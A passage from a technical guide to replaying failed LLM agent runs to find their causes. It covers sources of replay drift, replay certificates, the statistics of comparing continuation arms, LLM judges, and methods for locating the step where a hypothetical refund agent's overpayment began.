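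Replaying at temperature zero can also cause drift if the original agent ran at a higher temperature. In the earlier example, the refund agent wrote "240" with a probability of 0.8 after reading the outdated policy. At temperature zero it would write "240" almost every time, so the investigator would wrongly conclude that it never recovers unaided. Some hosted models do not offer temperature zero. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one user reported that gpt-5-nano accepted only a temperature of 1.

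A fixed random seed does not guarantee identical outputs either. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) described the outputs as "(mostly) consistent". OpenAI also began returning a system fingerprint, a code that changes when the company changes its systems in a way that could affect the output. Pakhomov and Nijkamp failed to reproduce any completion from a hosted model. None of the responses included a fingerprint, so they could not rule out that the service had discarded their seed.

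### Deterministic inference in 2026

A known solution to the batch-size problem is to make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations this way, and all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. Generation was slower, though. On a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. vLLM, another such program, also has one.

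These modes can slow down every request on a shared server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second in the ordinary mode. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower operations, and the rate fell to 415. They suggest that this slowdown may be why deterministic inference was still largely confined to debugging and verification. Their system generates text the ordinary way, rechecks recent tokens in batches of fixed size, and goes back if a token differs. Zhao and colleagues instead pad each batch to a constant size during generation, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant operations. Their guarantee does not extend to different hardware, software versions or number formats.

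Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested how reliable the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang are. They varied four things that should not affect a model's scores and checked whether the scores stayed the same to the last bit. With one of the two attention programs they tried, these were the numbers of matching comparisons:

| What varied | vLLM, Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, Gemma 3 4B |
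|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other requests in the batch | 296 of 296 | 296 of 296 | 242 of 296 | 256 of 296 |
| How the server divides a long prompt | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Whether the model generates a passage or reads it in the prompt | 384 of 384 | 3 of 384 | 192 of 384 | 3 of 384 |
| Whether the server reuses earlier work on the same text | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

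The last two rows matter a lot for replay. In the original run, the server may have kept the calculations it made while the model was writing its messages. In a replay, those messages arrive as finished text, so the server has to process them again. The agent's history is identical, but the scores for its next token can differ slightly. These differences rarely change the token itself. Qin and colleagues also built a server and formally verified that it is deterministic. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

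An investigator who runs an open model can therefore get repeatable replays by using the deterministic mode, after testing it on that model. The replays may still not match the original run. If the shop served its agent without that mode, the rounding at step 4 depended on other people's requests at that moment, and nobody recorded those requests.

### A different model under the same name

A provider can change a model without changing its name. Even new serving software affects a replay, because two programs that load the same weights generally return different scores, according to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026). A retired model is a bigger problem, because replaying the run on its successor changes the model in addition to whatever the investigator meant to test.

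In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 18 studies that had used OpenAI's models. Only five could be run, and none of those fully reproduced. Changes to the models may not be the only reason. For a failed agent, the best precautions are to log the most specific version name the provider offers and to replay the run soon after the failure.

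### Identical snapshots, different runs

Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied drift in the environment alone by replacing the language model with a script that knew the right answers. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent fills in the hidden cells of a grid by calling tools. The benchmark can make tools fail at random, as real services sometimes do, and the script retried each failed call up to ten times.

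They first ran the test with the failures switched off. They saved a snapshot, restored five copies, and compared hashes. The copies matched for all 108 distinct states they tried. The hash comparison also caught all 45 small changes they had deliberately made to snapshots, so it seemed sensitive enough.

Then they turned on the tool failures and took 24 states, covering six subject areas, shorter and longer tasks, and two points in the run. Every restored copy still had the correct hash. But when tools failed 5% of the time, the five copies behaved differently from one another in 17 of the 24 states, and when tools failed 20% of the time, they did so in 22. The program drew the failures from a stream of random numbers, and the snapshot did not record the run's position in that stream.

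Giving every copy the same seed looks like an easy fix. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp gave each state its own seed and counted the states, out of 24, in which two continuations diverged:

| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by re-executing the recorded actions | 0 | 0 |
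| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored copy | 9 | 20 |
| Live run and a restored copy that includes the stream's position | 0 | 0 |

The restored copies matched one another but often diverged from the live run, because each copy restarted the random number stream from the shared seed. If the live run had used 30 random numbers by the time of the snapshot, it continued with the 31st, while each copy started again from the first. The copies diverged from the live run in 38% and 83% of states, close to the 45% and 84% that Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated for unrelated random numbers. Saving the stream's position and restoring it before each continuation removed every divergence.

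Every run received the same grade as its counterpart because the script kept retrying until it succeeded, so comparing only outcomes would have missed these differences. A language model may not recover as reliably. For example, a refund agent that meets an unexpected timeout could issue the same refund twice, but nobody has measured how often this kind of drift changes a model's behaviour.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose the results with separate seeds as their main results after seeing the data. With the benchmark's single fixed seed, the copies diverged from the live run more often, in 18 and 24 states, so the choice did not exaggerate the problem.

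### Replay certificates

Comparing copies with one another cannot detect an error that they all share. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask investigators to publish a replay certificate, which is a measured rate at which unedited restored runs agree with a reference run. In practice, an investigator could produce one like this:

1. Decide what has to agree, such as the sequence of tool results or the final state, and what rate would be good enough.
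2. Restore the snapshot, change nothing, and continue with a fixed policy such as a script.
3. Compare the result with a run that never passed through the snapshot. This can be the live run or one rebuilt from the recorded actions.
4. Repeat this for other states and report the rate, counting any restorations that crashed.
5. Damage a few snapshots on purpose to confirm that the comparison notices.

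Even with no divergences in 24 states, the true divergence rate could still be as high as 14%. That calculation also assumes a random sample, and these states weren't chosen randomly. A certificate covers only the parts of the environment that the script used. If the script never opened the shop's email tool, the investigator still doesn't know whether that tool restored correctly.

How closely a replay must match the original run depends on the question. A strict counterfactual about this refund run needs an exact match, because otherwise a different timeout could explain the new result. An intervention only needs restored runs to have the same distribution of outcomes as the reference runs, so individual runs can differ as long as the agent overpays about as often.

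With a hosted model, the investigator can usually check only whether distributions agree. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp let a hosted model redo whole episodes, 52 of 56 calls no longer corresponded to a recorded call, which left about one per episode to compare. Showing that two distributions are similar takes many runs. If the agent overpays in 16 of 20 restored continuations and 15 of 20 reference continuations, the difference is 5 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval extends about 26 points either way, so the result is not evidence that the rates are equal. The investigator should set a margin for the acceptable difference in advance and add runs until the interval fits inside it or clearly won't.

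Certificates are not yet common. None of the earlier replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed reports one, including those that rerun agents from an intermediate point.

### SymTrace and 536 failed runs

*Repair or Resample?* shows how much replays still drift when they involve live models and websites. It introduces SymTrace, which records and replays multi-agent systems, and SymFail, a dataset of their failures. The researchers gave 200 web tasks to each of three frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. For each failure, three people independently marked the earliest correctable step, and a fourth made the final decision. All three chose the same step in 74% of cases.

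To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the original framework and returns the responses saved in its replay bundle until it reaches the chosen step. It matches each request by position and full content, and stops at the first mismatch. From the chosen step onwards, everything runs live.

The rebuilt part of the run can be trusted under four conditions:

1. The task, the starting point, the code and the settings are the same as before.
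2. The framework's own code always does the same thing when it receives the same responses.
3. The record includes every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run.
4. SymTrace matches each request before it returns the saved response, and checks each rebuilt step against a hash of the original.

Replaying saved responses doesn't require the live model to be deterministic, but it doesn't redo any changes that the original run made to a website. The study included all 536 failures, whether or not later steps depended on such changes.

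One study replayed each failure three times from the marked step without a repair, and reran each task three times from the beginning. A language model judged that the same failure recurred in 80.78% of the replays and 67.97% of the full reruns. For 52.43% of the failures, it recurred in all three replays, and for 41.42%, it recurred in all three reruns.

Every rebuilt step matched the original exactly, so the remaining differences came from the marked step or later, or from the judge. In one case, Wikipedia's API returned HTTP status 200 (success) in the original run but 429 (too many requests) in the replay. In another, three replays with identical histories gave three different unsupported answers. No tool calls came in between, so the variation must have come from the model. The judge was a smaller source of error. In a manual check of 72 verdicts, five were wrong, each because the judge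 missed a recurrence.

For 71% of the failures, the replay reused only two or three recorded events, so it held little fixed. These replays reproduced the failure 9.8 percentage points more often than full reruns did. With nine or more reused events, the advantage was 25.7 points. That is encouraging for long runs, though branching late also leaves less of the run that can change.

The 80.78% figure can't certify the replay because it mixes replay drift with the agent's ordinary variation between runs. Each reference run was included in the dataset because it had failed. If an agent would succeed in a fifth of continuations from a given step anyway, even a flawless replay would reproduce the failure only 80% of the time. Measuring drift separately would have required several reference continuations from the same step under the original conditions.

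The study's results show how easily a chance success can be mistaken for a repair. Unguided reruns repaired 6.90% of the failures within three attempts. Asking the system to reflect on its earlier answer repaired 4.29%, and adding a critic's instructions repaired 3.73%. At least one successful rerun was a lucky guess. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the pages the agents had loaded did not contain the data. The rerun gave the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that it was based on general historical patterns.

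Successful runs were unstable too. The researchers reran 54 of them three times each, and 39 failed at least once. More than half of the reruns failed (85 of 162), even at temperature zero.

SymTrace repaired 20.15% of the failures with a single targeted intervention. Rules and a language model first looked for symptoms such as a repeated action or an ignored error. SymTrace then restored the run to the suspicious step and added a hint that described the symptom. A generic hint at a random step repaired 3.73%, and the same hint at the last step repaired 1.31%, so replay alone does not explain the improvement. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the chosen step from the effect of the hint's content. Testing the generic hint at the suspicious step would have helped separate them.

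### Removing drift, measuring it or stopping

An investigator can remove many kinds of drift, but usually only if someone prepared before the failure, for example by saving the search index and the position of each random number stream. Setting the replay's clock to the original date removes most drift caused by the passage of time. With an open model, the team can also keep the weights and serving software and use a deterministic mode from the start.

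Other drift can only be measured. Nobody outside the provider can control the batch size on its servers, and live websites change without notice. The investigator can still compare the changed continuations with the control arm, as long as both run under the same conditions. Alternating between the two helps keep conditions the same. If the investigator runs 100 control continuations and then 100 with the current policy, the carrier's website might start returning 429 errors halfway through, and almost all of them would affect the second group.

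Alternating the runs does not help when only one group makes the affected call. Agents that have read the current policy request a delivery note, while those that have read the outdated policy have no reason to. If the carrier's website is down, the current policy will look worse than it is, and the comparison is invalid until the investigator finds another way to supply the note.

The experiment also fails if the original model is no longer available or the investigator cannot restore the environment to its earlier state, because any result would then describe a different agent or situation. It also fails if the original error no longer occurs. If the refund agent reads the outdated policy in 50 unedited continuations and pays the right amount every time, 50 correct refunds under the current policy would not show that the current policy helped. The original overpayment may have been a rare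 accident, or something may have changed since, and one recorded failure is not enough to tell which. The investigator should check for changes before testing any alteration.

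## Measuring whether the change averted the failure

Suppose the unedited continuations reproduce the overpayment at least some of the time. The investigator replaces the outdated policy at step 2 and lets the agent continue once, and the agent pays the correct 60 euros. This single success is weak evidence that the change averted the failure. If the agent pays the right amount 20% of the time even with the outdated policy, as in the earlier example, a change with no effect has a 20% chance of appearing to work. An investigator who tries ten useless changes once each has an 89% chance of seeing at least one appear to work.

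How often agents recover unaided varies a lot. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, replayed 50 failed runs from each of seven multi-agent set-ups. They restored each run to a local error and let it continue, either with the error left in or with a correction written by another model. With the error left in, the success rate ranged from 1.0% to 42.1% across the set-ups. In the set-up with the highest rate, which solved maths problems, the corrections raised it to 49.4%, a gain that could be due to chance. Without the uncorrected runs for comparison, the corrections could have seemed to rescue about half of the failures in that set-up.

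The effect of a change is therefore a difference between two success rates:

effect = P(y = 1 | changed observation) − P(y = 1 | recorded observation)

Both rates are for continuations from the same branch point, with the same rules for supplying tool results and the same number of steps left. The control arm estimates the second rate, much as the "paired placebo" does in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026). The original run does not belong in the control arm because the investigator picked it for having failed, so including it would bias the estimate downward.

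### Twenty continuations or five

Suppose the investigator runs 20 continuations in each arm:

| Policy returned at step 2 | Correct refunds | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated (control arm) | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| Current | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |

The difference is 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 30 to 77. The current policy almost certainly helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. These results fit well with the true rates of 20% and 70% assumed earlier.

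The intervals for the two rates are Wilson intervals. If x of n continuations succeed, p = x/n and z = 1.96, the limits are

l, u = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval for the difference comes from a method by the statistician Robert Newcombe, which combines the Wilson limits of both arms. With 1 for the changed arm, 0 for the control arm and d = p₁ − p₀, it runs

from d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₀ − p₀)²) to d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₀ − l₀)²)

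*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* (Shan, 2015) gives both methods in an equivalent form. Newcombe compared eleven methods, mostly on groups of 5 to 50. *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials* reports that Newcombe found this method more reliable than the simple ones.

The textbook alternative, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails badly in small samples. If all 20 control continuations overpay, it puts the agent's recovery rate between 0% and 0%, while the Wilson interval extends to 16%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested such intervals on simulated data with known success rates in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). Even with 100 data points, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

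Suppose the investigator stops after five continuations in each arm, with 1 success under the outdated policy and 4 under the current one. The difference is again 60 points, but the intervals for the two rates, 4% to 62% and 38% to 96%, overlap. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from just below 0 to 83 points, so the current policy might almost completely fix the failure or might have no effect.

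The separate intervals for two arms can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero. If 5 of 20 control continuations and 13 of 20 changed ones succeed, the separate intervals are 11% to 47% and 43% to 82%, but the interval for the difference is 9 to 62 percentage points. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against comparing error bars by eye for this reason. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 data points. In Arawjo's simulations, most intervals made by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the data) were too narrow below 100 data points. For a small replay experiment, Newcombe's method is therefore probably safer than the bootstrap interval Shah uses for the difference between arms.

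These formulas assume independent continuations. If the investigator reuses the same random seeds in both arms, the continuations form pairs and need a paired test, such as McNemar's. Independence also fails when the investigator pools continuations from several failed runs. Twenty continuations from each of ten runs are not 200 independent results, because some runs are easier to rescue than others. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole tasks.

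### How many continuations an effect needs

The investigator can estimate the necessary number in advance. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives this formula for the size of each group:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the success rates the investigator expects and p̄ is their average. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the agent recovers unaided in 20% of continuations, the formula gives:

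| Success rate after the change | Effect | Continuations in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 points | 10 |
| 70% | 50 points | 15 |
| 60% | 40 points | 23 |
| 40% | 20 points | 82 |
| 30% | 10 points | 294 |

Halving the effect nearly quadruples the number of repeats needed. The formula relies on the same approximation that fails in small samples, so the first two rows are best read as minimums. Ten repeats per arm, as in the earlier 60-step example, would reliably detect only changes that almost always avert the failure. They would usually miss an observation that contributes modestly to a failure, so a null result is weak evidence that the observation was harmless.

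### Other controls

The control arm does not show which property of the change made the difference. The current policy differs from the outdated one in content, and perhaps also in length and layout. Three more arms help separate these explanations. Two of these arms resemble REFLECT's placebo and wrong-step controls.

| Arm | Example in the refund run | What it rules out if the agent still overpays |
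|---|---|---|
| Neutral edit of equal length | At step 2, the search returns the outdated policy with its paragraph on gift cards reworded | Any new text at this point would have helped |
| Correction at the wrong step | At step 3, the investigator corrects the colour of the headphones in the order record | Any correction makes the agent more careful |
| Same information elsewhere | At step 1, the ticket includes the current refund rule, while the search still returns the outdated policy | Reading the current rule anywhere is enough |

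The last arm tests whether the agent failed because it lacked the rule or because the outdated page misled it. If the agent pays 60 euros as often when the rule is in the ticket, it needed the rule but could disregard the outdated page. If it still overpays, the outdated page may be overriding the correct rule, or the agent may trust search results more than tickets. The provenance swap described earlier would help distinguish these two explanations.

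The editing program can introduce errors. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) compares three versions of a multi-agent system from one frozen prefix: the intact version, a deliberately damaged one, and one with the damage reversed. Automatic checks confirm that the damage took effect and that the reversal restored the original value. For the refund run, the investigator could replace the outdated policy with the current one, change it back, and continue the run. If the agent then pays correctly more often than in the control arm, something other than the policy text has changed.

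Each extra arm needs about as many continuations as the main arms. If the neutral edit succeeds in 1 of 5 continuations, its true success rate could still be as high as 62%, so this result rules out very little.

### Testing many steps

Suppose the investigator alters one observation at each step of a 60-step run, and none of the alterations matters. Testing each alteration with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag three steps on average and, if the tests were independent, at least one step 95% of the time.

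The Holm correction guards against this. For each step, the investigator calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the alteration had no effect. The smallest of the 60 p-values must be below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, the next below 0.05/59, and so on until one fails. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.0003 for 3 against 15 successes out of 20, which would survive the correction. A result of 5 against 13 has a p-value of 0.02, which would not survive, although it would have been convincing if the investigator had tested only that step.

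Choosing the most promising step also exaggerates its effect, because a step that stands out in a small sample usually does so partly by chance. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from many points in their failed runs to find the step where the chance of success fell most. They began with 8 continuations from each of a series of points, narrowed down where the largest falls occurred, and then increased the sample to 32 on each side of the largest one. In 34 of the 47 runs of their main agent, the estimate of the selected fall then shrank so much that a different, less thoroughly tested fall became the largest.

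The totals of 32 included the continuations used to pick the step. It is better to estimate the effect from only new continuations. Using new data also reduces the correction for multiple tests, because an investigator who screens 60 steps and then retests only the best three needs to correct for three tests, not 60.

### Replaying only failed runs

Investigators naturally replay failed runs, but from those alone they can learn only that a change prevents some of the failures, not whether it would cause failures in runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

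Huang and colleagues also replayed 50 successful runs from each set-up, many of which contained local errors that had not made them fail. In MetaGPT, a team of agents answering multiple-choice questions, correcting an error raised the success rate of failed runs from 1.0% to 47.2% but lowered that of successful runs from 98.0% to 91.7%. If those rates held in everyday use, the corrections would cause more failures than they prevented whenever the system failed less than 12% of the time without them. With a sample of 50, however, the 6.3-point drop could be due to chance.

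Successful runs also need a control arm in which they are replayed unchanged. Huang and colleagues did this with the successful runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and handles files, and only 36.7% succeeded again. Without that comparison, almost any edit would have looked harmful.

Before deciding to replace the old policy throughout its index, the shop should also replay refunds that the agent handled correctly, because the current policy might lead the agent to reject returns that it used to accept.

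### Judging the outcome

All of these figures depend on how the investigator judges whether a continuation succeeded. The most dependable method is usually a program that checks the final state. In Canale and Soulis's simulated shop, the program compares refunds to the cent, cancellations, stock levels and required emails with the expected values. They tested this checker on 720 generated tasks, and it accepted every correct solution and rejected every run where the agent did nothing. But a check covers only what its author included. The refund run's outcome function checks only the amount paid, so it would accept a continuation that pays 60 euros and tells the customer to expect 240.

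Checking a rule that forbids an action, such as "no refund above 60 euros", requires only the log of tool calls. The check also works when a stub halts the replay at the first refund. But an agent can satisfy this rule by never answering the customer, or by paying 60 euros four times. The rule should at least limit the total refunded.

Some outcomes, such as whether an email is misleading, need a person or a model to judge them. A model's mistakes can shrink the measured effect or create a false one. If the model accepts 90% of correct outcomes and 20% of wrong ones, true success rates of 15% and 75% would appear as 30.5% and 72.5%, and the effect would fall from 60 to 42 points. Error rates that differ between the arms are worse. If both policies lead to success 20% of the time, but the judge accepts 10% of wrong outcomes under the outdated policy and 40% under the current one, the current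 policy appears to help by 24 points. This could happen if the judge treats the current policy's presence in the transcript as evidence that the agent followed it. Showing the judge only the final email and the payment record would remove that clue.

Good agreement with human raters does not guarantee a fair comparison. For ratings on a five-point scale, Arawjo found that false positives were most common when standard agreement measures stood between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, better agreement reduced the problem without eliminating it. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people label a random sample of the outcomes to measure the judge's bias. In its basic form,

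corrected rate = average judge verdict + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) in the labelled sample

Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels and 50 judged items. Twenty continuations in each arm produce only 40 emails, which is too few for the software, so the investigator might as well read them all.

### What counts as averted

An agent that avoids the original failure may still not do the job. Suppose the 40 continuations ended like this:

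| Outcome | Outdated policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 euros refunded | 3 | 15 |
| Nothing refunded | 0 | 2 |
| 240 euros refunded | 17 | 3 |

Agents avoided the overpayment in 17 of 20 continuations with the current policy and in 3 of 20 in the control arm, so the policy's effect on overpayment is 70 percentage points. Its effect on correct refunds is 60 points, because two agents with the current policy made a new mistake and refused the refund altogether. An investigator explaining the overpayment needs the first figure, but the shop also needs the second before adopting the change. It makes sense to report both, with a count of each new kind of failure.

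The change may also only delay the failure. An agent could refund 60 euros at step 4, then reread the order and refund another 180 euros at step 6 as a mistaken correction. A replay that stopped at step 5 would miss the second refund and count as a success. Continuations should therefore run until the agent finishes or reaches a step limit fixed in advance.

The step limit can affect the result. Shen and colleagues gave their agents 100 steps in total, so a continuation from step 60 had only 40 left, and 31% of the main agent's continuations ran out of steps. They repeated the first stage for ten runs, allowing the full 100 steps from every point. The largest fall stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs and moved later in the other four, so the shortage of steps had caused part of the apparent loss. Two arms from the same branch point have the same number of steps left,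 but the limit can still make a change look worse if it leads the agent to take a longer route, such as requesting a delivery note. Repeating both arms with a higher limit would show whether the limit affected the comparison.

Conversely, an agent can make a mistake and still reach the goal. In a test described in *Prefix Executability* (2026), an agent built on Llama 4 Maverick attempted at least one invalid step in 190 of 200 episodes, but 138 of those 190 ended in success. Whether such a recovery counts as averting the failure depends on the harm done in the meantime. If the refund agent pays 240 euros, notices the mistake and gets 180 back, the final balance is right, and the shop may be satisfied. But no later action could make up for an email that disclosed another customer's address.

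Some researchers set a threshold instead of measuring a difference. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) counts a repair as successful if its success rate over repeated replays reaches a chosen level and the unmodified run's rate stays below it. This suits a developer who wants a repair that works reliably. At a threshold of 70%, the current policy would pass with 15 successes out of 20, but its true rate could easily be below 70%, since the interval runs from 53% to 89%. A change that raises the success rate from 5% to 60% would fail despite its large effect.

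### Minimal failing prefixes

The control arm starts from a branch point partway through the run, so it cannot show whether the agent was already likely to fail before it took its first step. *Before the Fall*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, addresses this by comparing the chance of failure after each prefix with the chance of failure from the start. If F(k) is the probability that the agent fails when it continues after step k, the quantity of interest is

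F(k) − F(0)

A minimal failing prefix is the shortest prefix for which this difference reaches a chosen margin Δ.

In the refund run, F(2) is about 85%, since 17 of the 20 control continuations overpaid. Suppose the agent fails in only 30% of fresh attempts, because it usually words its search differently and finds the current policy. The difference is then 55 points, and if F(1) is still close to 30%, the trouble began at step 2. If fresh attempts also fail 85% of the time, nothing in this run made failure more likely. The paper calls this a prefix-0 failure. The current policy might still prevent it, but the cause would have to affect every attempt, such as a search tool that always ranks the old page first.

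The researchers built 120 tasks involving calendars, refunds and orders, files and emails, and inventory. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with four tool interfaces. Some failures occurred naturally. Others followed "soft" faults, which altered the agent's evidence, memory or tool arguments without directly putting the environment into a forbidden state. The researchers also injected persistent faults to check that the replay program worked.

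| Result | Natural failures | Failures after a soft fault |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of failure rose during the run | 13 | 7 |
| The agent was already likely to fail at the start | 5 | 20 |
| Unstable under replay | 7 | 23 |
| Total | 25 | 50 |

The method found a point of deterioration in about half of the natural failures. It found one in only 14% of the runs with soft faults, even though the researchers had planted an error in each of them. In another 40% of the soft-fault runs the agent would probably have failed anyway, and in the remaining 46% the replays were too inconsistent to classify. The samples are small and the models date from 2024, so the proportions may differ for current agents. The researchers conclude that replay should report uncertainty instead of assigning every failure to a particular prefix.

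## When an averted failure reveals its cause

If the agent pays the right refund in 15 of 20 continuations with the current policy and in 3 of 20 with the outdated one, replacing the outdated policy almost certainly helped. That alone doesn't establish that the outdated policy caused the overpayment. A supervisor who checked every payment would also have prevented it, but the lack of a supervisor doesn't explain why the agent chose 240 euros.

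### Four premises

To get from "changing this observation averted the failure" to "this observation caused the failure", an investigator needs four premises:

1. The restored run was in the same state as the original run at the branch point.
2. The edit changed the observation only in the respect that the explanation names.
3. The agent avoided the failure more often with the edit than without it.
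4. The edit worked by removing what the observation had contributed to the failure, and not by some unrelated route.

Nobody can check every part of a state, so the first premise is never certain. Before they change anything, Canale and Soulis re-execute every recorded action and confirm that each observation matches the recording byte for byte. Their environment is deterministic, so this is probably enough. Where tools fail at random, a hidden difference could still appear later, as it did with the random number stream that Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied. If both arms start from the same restored copy, they share whatever the copy lacks, so the difference between them is still an effect of the edit. But the edit might have had a different effect in the original situation. For example, if the restored login to the order system has expired, the experiment measures how much the policy matters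 to an agent that can't see the purchase date. A replay certificate addresses this doubt by comparing unedited restored runs with the original conditions.

The second premise can fail because most edits change several things at once, such as the policy's length, layout and content. The investigator can run the control edits described earlier and also replace only the sentence that sets the refund. If that isn't possible, the investigator should conclude only that something on the page mattered.

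The conclusion should also state which output replaced the recorded one. If the agent overpays just as often when the search returns nothing, the outdated policy increased overpayment relative to the current policy, but not relative to having no policy.

The third premise fails if the agent would have recovered anyway, as it often did in one of the set-ups that Huang and colleagues replayed. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a verified change of outcome after a repair as evidence of where the error was. If the agent often recovers without a repair, that evidence is weak unless there is a control arm.

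A large enough control arm resolves this objection for the average continuation but not for a single run. In the earlier example, the replacement would avert between 62.5% and 87.5% of the failures, so this customer's run probably, but not certainly, failed because of the outdated policy.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, compared several ways of rescuing failed runs. Switching to a stronger model rescued the most failures of every type, but they point out that this replaces the agent instead of repairing it. They also describe a misleading improvement, in which an 18-word instruction to return the shortest passage that answers the question raised a small model's score on a reading test by 66 points. Without the instruction, 96% of the model's responses already contained a correct answer, but the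 test had rejected most of them for their format. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model had been unable to find the answers.

An investigator can use the tests described earlier to check the explanation's other predictions. If the outdated policy misleads the agent, inserting it into a successful run should cause overpayments, and adding the current rule to the ticket should help less than replacing the page. These tests can't rule out every other explanation, but a rival would have to account for all of the results.

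### Redrawing one decision at a time

Replacing an observation tests a suspect that the investigator already has. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay*, published in June 2026, looks for the suspect by redrawing the agent's decisions. For each step k, it keeps the recorded actions before k, lets the same model choose again at k, and runs the agent forward many times. Because the original run failed, the effect of the step is

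effectₖ = 1 − P(failure | redraw at k)

The difficulty is that redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. Suppose, as before, that the refund agent fails in 30% of fresh attempts but in 80% once it has read the outdated policy:

| Redraw from | Failure rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, read the ticket | 30% | 70 points |
| Step 2, search for the policy | 30% | 70 points |
| Step 3, look up the order | 80% | 20 points |
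| Step 4, refund 240 euros | 80% | 20 points |
| Step 5, email the customer | 100% | 0 points |

Reading the ticket appears as responsible for the failure as the search, although the agent made no mistake in reading it. The whole effect of that step comes from the new search that follows.

Shah's solution is to select the point of commitment, the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that step, redrawing a decision no longer rescues the run. The rule works well when a single decision settles the outcome. In a synthetic three-step model whose middle step was decisive, redrawing the third step had no significant effect, so the rule correctly selected the second.

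In the refund run, the rule would mislead. The agent still has a 20% chance of recovering at step 4, so with enough continuations the rule selects the payment, the kind of step that Shah warns against blaming. With fewer continuations, the result depends on chance. If four of 20 redraws at step 4 recover, a standard bootstrap interval excludes zero and the rule selects the payment. If only three recover, the interval includes zero and the rule moves on to an earlier step. More data therefore makes the rule more likely to select the payment instead of the search.

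It helps to compare neighbouring steps instead. Shen and colleagues write V(hₜ) for the agent's chance of success after step t and calculate the drop at each step:

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

In the refund run, the chance of success starts at 70%, falls to 20% at step 2, when the search returns the outdated policy, and falls to zero at step 4, after the payment. The drops always add up to the chance of success at the start, here 70 points. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. The refund run would be a cliff, because step 2 accounts for 50 of the 70 points. That drop still combines the effects of the agent's choice of search words and the search tool's response, so the investigator has to replace the response to separate them.

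A replay can also keep the later steps as recorded instead of redrawing them. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) studies agents that search several times before answering. One of its methods repairs the results of a single search, keeps the other searches and forces the agent to answer. Another lets the agent continue freely from the repaired search. The first method prevents random variation in later searches from affecting the comparison, but it also keeps searches that the agent may have chosen only because of the faulty results.

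Both of Shah's methods for assigning responsibility redraw only the agent's actions, although the software can also replace observations. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, shows that considering only actions can lead a method to identify the wrong cause. In a simulated payment system, messages between financial services could be late, duplicated or lost. Sharma planted 365 failures in these messages, and the failures cost $114,383 in total. A method that could change only the agent's steps attributed all of them to the agent. Sharma notes that this was inevitable because the method could not identify a message as the cause. The agents were fixed programs, not language models.

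### Sharing responsibility between two steps

Some failures require two mistakes. In another of Shah's synthetic models, a run fails only if its first two steps both go wrong, and a third step is irrelevant. A redrawn step goes wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other.

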